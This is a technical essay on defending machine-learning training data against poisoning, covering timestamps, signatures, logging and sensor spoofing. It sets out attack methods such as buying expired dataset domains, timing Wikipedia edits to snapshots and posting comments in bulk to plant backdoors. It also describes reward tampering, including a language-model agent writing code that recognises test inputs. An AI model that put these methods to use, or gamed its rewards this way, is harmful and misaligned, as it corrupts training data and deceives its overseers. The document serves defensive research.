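The theorem assumes that attackers can't set dates directly, so every poisoned sample must be dated between the start and end of the attack. HuffPost fits this assumption fairly well, since an outsider might get a false headline published but couldn't backdate it.

On most of the web, a site's owner can put any date on a page. Suppose an attacker writes 24 poisoned pages in one afternoon and dates one to each of the last 24 months. If a company downloaded everything at once, sorted it by stated date and trained a separate classifier on each month's data, all 24 classifiers would be trained on a poisoned page.

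Stated dates are unreliable even without an attacker. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages from before certain cutoff dates. A language model checked the 38,879 results and flagged 33% as containing information from after the cutoff. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Many pages have no usable date. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked for dates for 5,565 pieces of web evidence in a fact-checking dataset. They found a trustworthy date on the page for 40%. Another 40% had only the time when an archive saved the page, and 19% had neither.

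A collector can instead record when it first saw each text, sign that record, and have an outside service certify the date. The certificate proves only that the text existed by that date, but this is enough for the earliness guarantee. If the collector already had a text in April, an attacker who started in May didn't write it.

| What happened | Stated date | First-seen date |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker writes a page in December and dates it March | March | December |
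| An honest author publishes a page in March, and the crawler finds it in December | March | December |
| A new owner replaces the text of a March page in December | Often still March | December, if the collector hashes the text |

The hash matters because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put new pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, the attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures. A first-seen date attached to the address, rather than to a hash of the picture, would make the new pictures look old.

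However, harmless edits also change a picture's hash. Of 3.3 million pictures in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Under a strict first-seen rule, a picture that its owner had only resized would count as new.

First-seen dates are also useful only after a crawler has been collecting for some time, because every page found on the first crawl gets the same date. A slow crawler can also make a short attack look long. If an attacker posts a thousand pages in one week of May and the crawler finds them gradually until December, their dates span eight months, so a guarantee against attacks lasting up to three months would not cover this one.

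An attacker can also change a headline's date by delaying it, without anyone making a false statement. Suppose the attacker from May had already blocked an honest headline in March and then let it through in May. The collector truthfully signs May as the first-seen date, and May's classifier learns from the headline instead of March's. Wang and Feizi allow for this by counting the headline as removed in March and inserted in May. The attack's earliness is therefore 10 months instead of 8, so a guarantee for 8 months doesn't cover it. The dates alone don't reveal the delay, but if the publisher numbers its headlines, a missing number in March might.

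In reinforcement learning, an attack can also affect data collected after it ends. If poison changes the model car's policy in May, the car drives differently in September and records different pictures. The definitions compare the collected data with the data that would exist without the attack, and these pictures differ from that data even though they are genuine and correctly dated. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies guarantees for online learning, where an attacker can watch the learner and adapt.

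### Edits timed to a snapshot

Correct dates don't stop an attacker who knows when the data will be copied. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many training datasets use complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently.

Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach each article:

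expected time = start of this copy + (time of the article in the last copy − start of the last copy)

If the program reached an article nine hours into the last copy of Wikipedia, it will probably reach it at about the same point in the next one. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time each article was copied, so researchers worked it out from which edits the copy included. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of these reconstructed times, which were uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average.

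About 32% of the corrections in Wikipedia's edit history took more than an hour. Combining these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates.

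Temporal aggregation would confine a single attack of this kind to one month's data, as long as the collector dated each article by its latest change. If the collector used the creation date instead, text poisoned today could be dated 2009. But a model trained on just one copy sees no older versions of the article to counteract the false one. An attacker could also repeat the edits at every copy for two years, which would take patience but not much work. Wang and Feizi argue that how early an attack starts and how long it lasts are closely tied to its difficulty, but this case suggests that the connection can be weak.

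Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed edit. The second is to hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch, and neither helps against changes that look correct to a human editor.

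### Poison that stays online

More recent attacks don't need precise timing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages and leaves them there for a crawler to find. They estimated the chance that a comment would end up in a training set:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages survive filtering ≈ 0.13%

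Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though they tested it only in simulation.

A comment posted today under an article from 2015 would get the article's date, so a collector would have to date each passage separately. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier.

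Some real sources of bad data have already outlasted the periods in the HuffPost test. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that opponents of AI use to feed junk to web crawlers. Common Crawl, a public web archive, saved pages from one of them, Nepenthes, in early 2025 and was still saving them in 2026. One page entered the training dataset FineWeb with a timestamp matching the archive's to the second. Another program, Poison Fountain, writes a new text for every request, so a list of known bad hashes would miss it. Crawl records are more useful because they show which documents came from a source that later turned out to be bad. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether any of this changed a model.

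An attack that never stops eventually reaches every voting classifier. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) makes a related distinction, for models that learn one task after another, between attackers who poison a fixed number of tasks and those who poison a number that grows in proportion to time. Poisoning even one task can matter, and *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences are unsuitable when an attacker concentrates on one task, because they are designed for cases where only a small fraction of the data is poisoned.

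Voting methods have advanced since 2023. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends such guarantees from classification to text generation by having 20 language models vote on each token. In one test, the attacker manipulated 10% of the training data to influence what the model wrote about Donald Trump. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against a single model and 1.9% against the 20. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees by calculating how much false labels could change each classifier, so it needs far fewer classifiers. Temporal aggregation still assumes that one poisoned headline gives the attacker control of a classifier's vote, so a similar calculation might extend its guarantees beyond 8 to 11 months.

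## What do these measures cost?

Protecting records adds bytes to messages, takes computing time, and can make the learner wait for a record to be verified. Delay matters more for a robot that learns while it moves than for a company that can take a minute to sign a month of collected headlines at once. A failed check can also make good data unavailable, and someone has to create, store and replace the keys.

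### A budget for 1,000 records a second

Suppose a robot's sensors together produce 1,000 records a second. Each record could carry a 32-byte MAC, a 64-byte Ed25519 signature, or a 2,420-byte signature from ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. Or the robot could compute a Merkle root once a second and sign only that.

| Protection | Added bytes per second | Added per day |
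|---|---|---|
| MAC on every record | 32,000 | 2.8 GB |
| Ed25519 on every record | 64,000 | 5.5 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 on every record | 2,420,000 | 209 GB |
| Ed25519 on one root per second | 64 | 5.5 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 on one root per second | 2,420 | 209 MB |
| MAC on every record, ML-DSA-44 on one root per second | 34,420 | 3.0 GB |

Signing every record with ML-DSA-44 adds 19 megabits a second. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (Gambo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports measured speeds of 30 to 41 megabits a second on an encrypted Wi-Fi link between two desktop computers. The signatures alone would use about half of that link's capacity or more.

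Sie (2026), in *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, gives a similar comparison for 116-byte sensor records. Each record grows to 2,536 bytes with its own ML-DSA-44 signature, but averages 140 bytes with one signature per 100 records and 118 bytes with one per 1,000. Batching also makes stronger signatures practical. ML-DSA-65, the next version up, has 3,309-byte signatures according to *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware signer that uses it. At one signature a second, ML-DSA-65 adds less than a kilobyte per second compared with ML-DSA-44.

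The saving depends on how many records the receiver gets. A receiver with the whole batch can rebuild the tree and needs only the signature. If one record is missing, the receiver also needs that record's hash. A receiver with only a few records needs a Merkle proof of up to ten hashes, or 320 bytes, for each. Attaching a proof to every record could add 320,000 bytes a second, five times as much as signing every record with Ed25519.

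Space is tighter on CAN FD, a common network inside cars, where a message holds at most 64 bytes of data. An Ed25519 signature would fill one message, and an ML-DSA-44 signature would need 38. Designers can use a shortened MAC instead. With MAVLink's six-byte tag, a forger has a one in 281 trillion chance of guessing correctly on each try.

### Signing times

Several signature methods were timed on one core of a server processor, and the figures for the Cortex-M4, a common small controller, come from published work. Ed25519 was not among the methods, but ECDSA on the P-256 curve, another elliptic-curve method, gives a rough idea of its speed. All times are in milliseconds.

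| Method | Signature size in bytes | Signing, server | Verifying, server | Signing, Cortex-M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 0.022 | 0.070 | – |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 23 to 72 |
| Falcon-512 | 656 | 0.207 | 0.036 | 80 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17,088 | 22.9 | 1.53 | 2,200 |

A server can easily sign and verify every record with ML-DSA-44. Signing 1,000 records takes 61 milliseconds and verifying them takes 18, which is faster than verifying P-256 signatures. *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026) reports slower times of 0.28 milliseconds to sign a record and 0.10 to verify one, but these would still use only part of one core. The fastest signer in that comparison was HAWK, the scheme that Anthropic's attack weakened in July.

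The small controller can't sign 1,000 records per second, because at 23 milliseconds per signature they would take 23 seconds. The software that achieves this speed also needs 44 kilobytes of working memory, and a version that needs only 5 kilobytes takes 72 milliseconds per signature.

ML-DSA's signing time also varies. The signer makes a candidate signature, tests it, and starts again if it fails. ML-DSA-44 needs 4.25 attempts on average, with no upper limit. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam, 2026) reports times for 10,000 signatures made on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a controller board that costs about four dollars. The average was 183 milliseconds, but one signature in a hundred took 584 milliseconds or more, and the slowest took 1,157.

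Each extra attempt took about 29 milliseconds, so a signature takes more than a second if the first 32 attempts fail. The chance of that is about

(1 − 1/4.25)³² ≈ 1 in 5,300

A Pico that signs one root a second would therefore miss its deadline about once every 90 minutes. The designer has to allow for this, because a receiver that treats every late signature as an attack would raise regular false alarms.

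### How long must a record wait?

Signing less often uses fewer bytes and less computing time, but records stay unsigned for longer. The table assumes 1,000 records a second and the faster ML-DSA-44 software on the Cortex-M4.

| Time between roots | Signature bytes per second | Share of controller's time | Longest wait before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No batching | 2,420,000 | 2,300% | None |
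| 50 milliseconds | 48,400 | 46% | 50 milliseconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 24,200 | 23% | 100 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 2,420 | 2.3% | 1 second |
| 1 minute | 40 | 0.04% | 1 minute |

The shares cover only the signatures. The controller also has to hash every record and build the tree.

With one signed root a second, a record waits half a second on average. That is too long for steering the model car, which takes ten pictures in that time. But the car's computer can check a picture's MAC as soon as the picture arrives, then use the picture to steer. The learner can keep the picture in a provisional part of the replay buffer until the signed root arrives.

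If the camera fails before signing, the current batch has no signature. Sie points out that records stored only on the device would then be lost, and suggests sending them immediately and signing their hashes later. The receiver would still have the pictures and their MACs, but would have no proof to show outsiders.

Batching also means one lost signature leaves 1,000 records unproven. Gambo and colleagues found a similar effect when they packed many readings into one network packet. Losing a packet meant losing every reading in it, but no readings were lost with retransmission. Lost signed roots should also be resent, since each resend adds only 2,420 bytes.

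### Authenticated messages in ROS 2

ROS 2 usually sends messages through DDS, a messaging standard with an optional security layer. The layer controls who may send and receive messages, encrypts them and adds a tag to each. ROS 2's tools for setting up this layer are called SROS2.

*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that SROS2 almost doubled latency (the time a message takes to arrive) in some cases. *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) found a smaller effect, with security raising mean latency from 72 to 77 milliseconds and lowering throughput by 1%.

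Gambo and colleagues tested DDS directly, without ROS 2. Over Wi-Fi, enabling security raised the latency of 32-byte messages from about 1.9 to 2.1 milliseconds, and that of 8,192-byte messages from 3.5 to 4.0 milliseconds. These increases were smaller than the Wi-Fi link's fluctuations. Over a wired connection, the fixed overhead of protecting each small message was more noticeable, but protecting messages in batches reduced it.

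A small delay can matter in fast control loops. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), four-legged robots exchange control messages 100 to 1,000 times a second. At the top rate, an extra delay of 0.2 milliseconds takes up a fifth of the time between messages.

Averages can also hide brief overloads. Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, ran SROS2 on the onboard computer of a real four-legged robot. Mean processor use rose from 31% to 40%, but peak use rose from 65% to 89%. Peak memory use rose from 2.2 to 3.1 gigabytes while the robot set up its secure connections, then returned to about the earlier level. The secured robot also used a different network path, so cryptography may not explain the whole increase.

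### How an overloaded logger loses records

Suppose 1,000 records arrive every second, but the logger can sign and store only 800. The backlog grows by 200 a second. If the logger has room for 1,000 waiting records, the space is full after five seconds. From then on, it has to discard 200 records a second or make the sensors wait.

When an overloaded logger loses records, the effect on an audit depends on where the loss happens. If the logger discards records before numbering and signing them, the remaining log passes every check, even with a fifth of the data missing. If it signs the records and then loses them on the way to the disk, the tags no longer match, and an ordinary overload looks like tampering. An attacker can cause either kind of loss by flooding the logger with harmless events. Slow cryptography makes this easier because the logger reaches its limit sooner.

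*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger meant to reduce these losses. It runs on Linux servers and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Nitro is designed for an intruder who leaves traces in the log while breaking in, then gains full control and tries to erase them. It therefore signs each record inside the operating system as soon as the event happens, and immediately replaces the key.

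Two earlier loggers also replace their keys but handle the tags differently. KennyLoggings stores a readable tag for every record, which leaves it open to tail truncation. QuickLog2 keeps only one combined tag for the whole log, much like Ma and Tsudik's design, so the auditor can't tell which records changed if the tag doesn't match.

Nitro combines the two approaches. For each record, it does the following:

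1. It makes a MAC of the record with the current key and merges it into a running tag.
2. It derives the next key from a secret value, and replaces the secret value too.
3. Every so often, it encrypts a copy of the running tag with a mask derived from the old secret value, and stores the copy with the log.
4. It overwrites the old key and the old secret value.

The merging step in symbols is

new running tag = old running tag ⊕ MAC(key; record)

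where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The auditor has the first key and the first secret value, and can recompute everything.

Suppose Nitro stores an encrypted tag after every 100 records, and an intruder alters record 730. The stored tags match up to record 700, so the auditor knows the first 700 records are intact. The intruder can't pass off those 700 as the whole log, because that would require the unencrypted tag from record 700, and the mask needed to decrypt it no longer exists.

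With a single running tag, the processor's cores would have to take turns signing. Nitro gives each core its own key, secret value and tag, 48 bytes in total, so 36 cores can sign at the same time. KennyLoggings keeps about 3.2 megabytes of keys ready in memory. Each Nitro tag fixes the order of only one core's records, so a learner whose sensor programs ran on several cores would still need sequence numbers and exact binding to put the records together.

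Nitro also writes to the disk less often. It can keep signed records in memory, since an intruder could alter them just as easily on the disk. Each core collects records for 200 milliseconds before passing them to a shared 64-megabyte buffer, which Nitro empties once a second. A power cut could therefore destroy roughly the last 1.2 seconds of records. Nitro's records are also smaller, averaging 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

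Zhao and colleagues ran seven demanding workloads, such as a simulated mail server, 30 times each on a 36-core virtual machine. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2 and eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection. They also built eAudit-SEC, which adds Nitro's cryptography to eAudit but leaves out Nitro's parallel signing and buffering.

| Logger | Detects tampering | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
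| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

Adding cryptography to eAudit multiplied its losses by about 35. Nitro used the same cryptography and lost less than eAudit did without it, so most of the difference between the two loggers came from how they moved and stored data.

QuickLog2 added between 15.9% and 895.1% to the workloads' processor time, so at the upper end logging took almost nine times as much computing as the work itself. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in these stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs such as a web browser. The stress tests were meant to overload the loggers, so fewer records should be lost in normal use. But even a 2.2% loss would leave a learner without 22 of every 1,000 records, perhaps all from the busiest moments.

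A variant called Nitro-R discards repeated events before signing them, which reduces the overhead by another 34% on average. An investigator doesn't need the same event twice within a second, but discarding repeated rewards would be a mistake, because two identical rewards in a row are separate results.

### Stop or continue?

If the security system fails, the robot can stop using the data or continue without protection. *AXON* (Sánchez de la Fuente, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for ROS 2's usual messaging layer in which two computers don't communicate if they can't set up the required security. An attacker therefore can't force them back to an unprotected connection.

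But an attacker who can interrupt the security system can then interrupt the robot. In one of AXON's modes, the sender gets a new key from an outside key service after every ten messages. At 1,000 messages a second, the sender needs 100 keys a second for each receiver. If the service failed, the sender would run out of keys within 10 milliseconds unless it had fetched some in advance.

Batching also makes strict deadlines more likely to reject valid but delayed records, a problem MITRE warns about, because records spend part of the allowed time waiting to be signed. Suppose the robot signs one root a second, signing takes 23 milliseconds, and the learner rejects any record whose signature arrives more than 1.2 seconds after capture. Without an attack, every record passes. If an attacker delays the signatures by 0.7 seconds, without forging or dropping anything, 52% of the records fail.

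The robot can avoid this choice by treating different failures differently, and by using looser rules for learning than for steering.

| Failure | Steering | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong MAC | Reject the record | Reject the record |
| Valid MAC, but the record is late | Ignore it, and slow down if too few recent records arrive | Accept it if its labels match |
| Valid MACs, but the batch's signature is late | Continue | Set the batch aside until the signature arrives |
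| The log is full | Continue at reduced speed | Pause weight updates |

An attacker who only slows traffic can then delay learning but can't permanently remove records, as long as the robot has room to store the waiting batches. This storage needs a limit, or the attacker could fill the robot's memory.

### Keys

Giving each sensor its own key limits the damage from a stolen key, but operators have to issue a new key for every replacement sensor and update every receiver. After a theft, they also have to decide which records signed with the stolen key they can still trust. The records' timestamps don't help, because the thief can backdate forged records.

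Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes dating a record by when an independent public log received it. Suppose a thief steals the camera's key at ten o'clock and the owner revokes it at noon. If the thief submits a forged record at one o'clock and dates it nine o'clock, the log's time shows that the record arrived after the key was revoked. Forgeries submitted between ten and noon would still pass, so the owner also has to estimate when the theft happened.

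Some signature methods make key management harder. LMS relies only on hash functions, which makes it a cautious choice, but each key pair can sign only a fixed number of times. A common size allows 1,024 signatures, which according to Sie last 2.8 years if the key signs one root a day. At one root a second, they last 17 minutes.

The signer must also never use the same one-time LMS key twice, or an attacker may be able to forge signatures. Restoring a backup or copying a device's memory can accidentally cause a key to be reused. Sie recommends keeping the key counter in hardware that can only count upwards and skipping some numbers after each restart. ML-DSA doesn't need a counter, which is a good reason to prefer it on a robot that people often switch off and repair.

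### A robot, a data centre and a stored dataset

For a robot, the main constraints are delay and limited processing power. MACs let it use readings immediately, and each sensor can sign a hash-tree root about once a second. The robot also needs spare computing capacity, because a logger that keeps up with the average load may fail during the busiest part of a drive.

A data centre has plenty of computing power for signatures. Bursts of records and slow storage are bigger problems. Storing each record before answering, as Shaw's software does, can limit throughput more than the cryptography does. Machines can use MACs to authenticate the records they exchange and can sign batches in parallel, with a separate chain for each source.

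A server can sign a stored dataset after the drive, so the car doesn't have to wait for signatures. The server could sign an hour's 72,000 pictures individually with ML-DSA-44 in about four seconds, but the signatures would take up 174 megabytes. A single signature on the root of a hash tree covering all the pictures would take up 2,420 bytes. Programs must then check the data each time they load them, which took up 5% to 13% of loading time in Sentry, and someone must renew the evidence before its algorithms become insecure.

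MACs with batched signatures are enough if the receiver trusts itself and outsiders can wait for proof. The sensor, not the onboard computer, has to sign each root, because the onboard computer also has the MAC keys. A crash can leave the data recorded since the last signed root unproven, so the time between roots should be no longer than the gap in proof the owner can accept.

MACs and periodic signed roots are not enough if an outsider has to act on a single record at once. For example, if a robot's position reading opens a gate that belongs to another company, the gate can't wait for the next root. Giving that company the MAC key would let it forge readings, so the reading needs its own signature.

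## Which attacks pass every check?

If someone tricked the robot's position sensor, the signed reading would still open the other company's gate. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed. According to *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), physical attacks can often bypass authentication and encryption because they act before either is applied. Mistakes and tricks that the learner itself discovers can also corrupt the data before it is signed.

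### Deceiving the sensor

A sensor turns a physical effect into an electrical signal and then into a number. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on sensor hardware, describes two ways to falsify that number. An attacker can send a signal of the type the sensor measures, but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as a laser that overwhelms a camera. This is called an out-of-range signal. An attacker can also send a cross-field signal, which is of a different type, such as a sound that shakes a motion sensor. In both cases the value is already false when the signer receives it.

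*Siren Song* (2025), which studies attacks on headsets, models the effect of sound on an accelerometer as a sum:

measured acceleration = true acceleration + A × false acceleration caused by the sound

Here A depends on how much the sound weakens before it reaches the device. The device would sign the sum, and the record contains nothing to distinguish its two parts.

High-pitched sound can look like slow movement, because the sensor takes readings only at intervals. If the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the sound makes it vibrate 20,002 times a second, it completes slightly more than 20 vibrations between readings. The readings then rise and fall twice a second.

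*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect against drones that film and follow a person. The drone's camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to hold it steady. Sound falsifies the gyroscope's readings, so the motors correct for movement that isn't happening and the camera swings. The tracking software may then start to follow someone else standing nearby.

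In simulation, the drone switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. In bench and flight tests on a commercial drone, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time. Signing the pictures would not have revealed the attack, because each one was a genuine view from where the camera was pointing.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has studied an identical gimbal and can track the drone and both people in real time. The most reliable version of the attack also requires attaching a sound source to the drone. In the attacks that Xiao and colleagues surveyed, sound worked against motion sensors and similar devices from at most 7.7 metres away. Some laser attacks worked from more than 10 metres, but keeping a beam on a distant sensor often requires a fixed installation.

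An attacker can stage the scene without special equipment, for example by putting tape on the floor or a screen in front of the lens.

### Signers that vouch for the wrong thing

In August 2025, Nikon added a signing service to its Z6 III camera. The service follows C2PA, an industry standard for signed information about where a file came from. On 4 September, Nikon confirmed "a technical issue" and suspended the service. It later told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued and that the signatures on existing images no longer proved their origin, according to the email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

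Nikon's email did not explain the fault, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) gives the account of Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered it. By misusing one of the Z6 III's shooting modes, Horshack got it to sign a picture from a camera that had no certificate. He later got a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. He didn't need to steal a key, because the Z6 III itself signed an image it had not taken.

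Invalidating the certificates also removed the proof from genuine photographs, since a verifier can't tell which images came from the misused shooting mode. Invalidation works only if verifiers check for it. According to PetaPixel, the available checking tools didn't do this by default and continued to accept the pug image, but they rejected it when the check was switched on. Filtering training images by signature requires the same check. Almost a year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the signing service was still disabled.

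A designer could try to protect a signer from tampering by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, as Luo and Suh did with their timestamping program. The processor signs an attestation, a statement identifying the program running there. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that counted as fully updated and trusted.

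The attackers extracted the key by watching the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. The same data written to the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result, and they used these repetitions to work out the key. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

Researchers with a stolen key could sign any attestation they liked. In one demonstration, they ran programs without protection on a graphics processor and still passed NVIDIA's check for protected computing. A dishonest data-centre operator could use the same method to falsely claim that an approved program had computed the rewards.

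The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Intel calls such attacks out of scope for its protection in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. That position makes sense for customers who trust the data centre's operator, but Chuang and colleagues point out that some services use these processors to avoid having to trust the operator. Some of those services are now adding checks that a processor is in a known, secure location. The attack was on server processors, so it doesn't show how easily someone could extract a key from a camera or a small sensor.

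### Honest records of bad data

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes signing a manifest for every dataset, program and model used in training. The manifest contains hashes of the data and the labels, so nobody can change a label unnoticed after signing. The design assumes that the operating systems, signing tools and certificate authorities are secure. It can't detect a label that was already wrong when the dataset's creator signed the manifest.

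If a tired or dishonest worker had put Dahme's 48 wrong labels on the truck recordings before signing, every signature would be valid, and the network would still learn to mistake trucks for cars.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a technician mounts the model car's position sensor with its zero point 3 centimetres to the right of the lane centre.

| Car's true position | Signed reading | Reward |
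|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | 3 cm to the left | 0.7 |
| 3 cm to the right | 0 cm | 1.0 |

The car learns to drive 3 centimetres too far to the right even though the sensor works, the clock is accurate and no record is missing.

Web crawlers also record bad data faithfully, as when Common Crawl saved the junk page from Nepenthes that ended up in FineWeb.

Restricting the sources can reduce the risk of bad data. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) describes a way for patients to donate their health records to a company that trains a diagnostic model. The company also receives proof that each record came from the hospital's website, so a malicious patient can't invent one. The proof would still be valid if a doctor had entered the wrong diagnosis, so someone still has to judge the hospital's accuracy.

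The remaining work is to inspect the data themselves. Berghoff considered it unrealistic to check a whole training set by hand. Automatic methods mostly group similar samples and look for suspicious groups, sometimes also using the network's responses to the data. In 2020, Berghoff judged these methods not yet reliable, especially against more sophisticated poisoning.

Signed records are useful once someone has found the fault. If the technician discovers the badly mounted position sensor, the log shows which readings came from it and when. The owner can then correct those readings by 3 centimetres, recompute the rewards and retrain the car. Without reliable records of each reading's source, the owner might have to discard the whole dataset.

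### A true record of the wrong reward

A learner's update rule reinforces whatever raised its reward, whether that was good driving or a trick. Suppose the model car's learner can also control the car's speed, and the position sensor finds the lane centre by looking for a strip of tape. The car is 9 centimetres from the centre, so the reward should be 0.1. The learner could get a reward of 1 instead in several ways.

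| What happens | Does a signed log expose it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker on the network changes 0.1 to 1 | Yes, because the tag no longer fits |
| The learner's software overwrites the formula in the reward program | Yes, if the receiver recomputes the reward from the signed position reading |
| The car pushes the loose tape until it is under the sensor | No, because the sensor correctly measures its distance from the tape |
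| The car moves to the lane centre and parks there | No, because both the reading and the reward are correct |

Researchers call it reward tampering when a learner interferes with the process that produces its reward, as it does by overwriting the formula or moving the tape. Parking is different because the reward process works as its designer intended, but the designer forgot to require the car to move.

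The learner's own arithmetic favours parking. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a constant reward r at every step has a total discounted value of

r / (1 − γ)

Over 10 steps, a parked car earns 1 per step, for a total of 10. A car that drives well but averages 2 centimetres from the centre earns 0.8 per step, for a total of 8.

Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward speed, so a parked car would have earned no reward. But if speed is all that counts, a car that weaves within its lane can earn as much as one that drives straight. OpenAI described a real case in 2016, in which a learner scored highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling through the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

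The same problem can arise when a language-model agent earns its reward by passing software tests. The agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Ghosh's verifier could then compute the reward correctly from a complete, signed record of the agent's commands, but the agent would still be rewarded for code that doesn't solve the general problem.

Signing the records preserves evidence for a human reviewer, although it doesn't correct the reward rule. A reviewer would quickly notice the parked car in a log where hundreds of almost identical pictures each have a reward of 1. But someone has to look at what earned the rewards, because every automatic check on the records passes.

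### Second sensors and the laws of motion

A second sensor may reveal that the first is wrong if the two rely on different evidence. If the model car also measured its distance from the walls, moving the tape would change one position reading but not the other. Two cameras that both look for the tape would make the same mistake.

An attacker can also try to fool both sensors at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added false cars and pedestrians to 400 recorded street scenes by placing matching signals in the camera picture and the LiDAR scan. The detection program accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

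Khan and Hasan edited the recorded data instead of building the light projector and signal injector that an attack on a real car would need. A real attacker would have to keep both false signals at the same apparent place, and within tens of milliseconds of each other, while the car moved. A second sensor therefore makes the attack harder but can't rule it out. Xiao and colleagues similarly find that neither combining sensors nor feedback control nor intelligent perception can fully protect a machine from false signals.

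The receiver can also check whether a reading is physically possible. If the model car can move sideways at no more than 20 centimetres a second, its position can change by at most 1 centimetre between readings, so a jump from 9 to 2 centimetres must be false. But an attacker who increases the error by half a centimetre with each reading can pass this check while the car is moving slowly. After 14 readings, or 0.7 seconds, the error is 7 centimetres.

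A program could compare the drone's gyroscope readings with its camera images. If the gyroscope shows a steady camera while the whole scene sweeps sideways, one of the two must be wrong. The program can't always determine which, so the designer has to decide what the drone should do when the two conflict.

### Does the feedback fit the learner's own estimates?

A trained learner's estimates of how much reward to expect are another source of evidence. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) uses them to detect an attacker who replaces the sensor data.

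The attacker first watches the machine to learn how it responds to commands, then sends the learner made-up states that follow the same pattern while steering the real machine towards disaster. The learner has no model of the machine, only the Q estimates it learned from genuine data before the attack.

If those estimates are accurate, Q should equal, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At each step, the learner computes

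deviation = Q(state, action) − reward − γ × (highest Q in the next state)

This is the error that ordinary Q-learning tries to reduce, with its sign reversed. The learner averages the deviations separately for each combination of state and action, and ignores combinations it has seen too rarely. It raises an alarm if the size of any average exceeds

(1 + γ) × ε

where ε is the largest error it allows for in its Q estimates.

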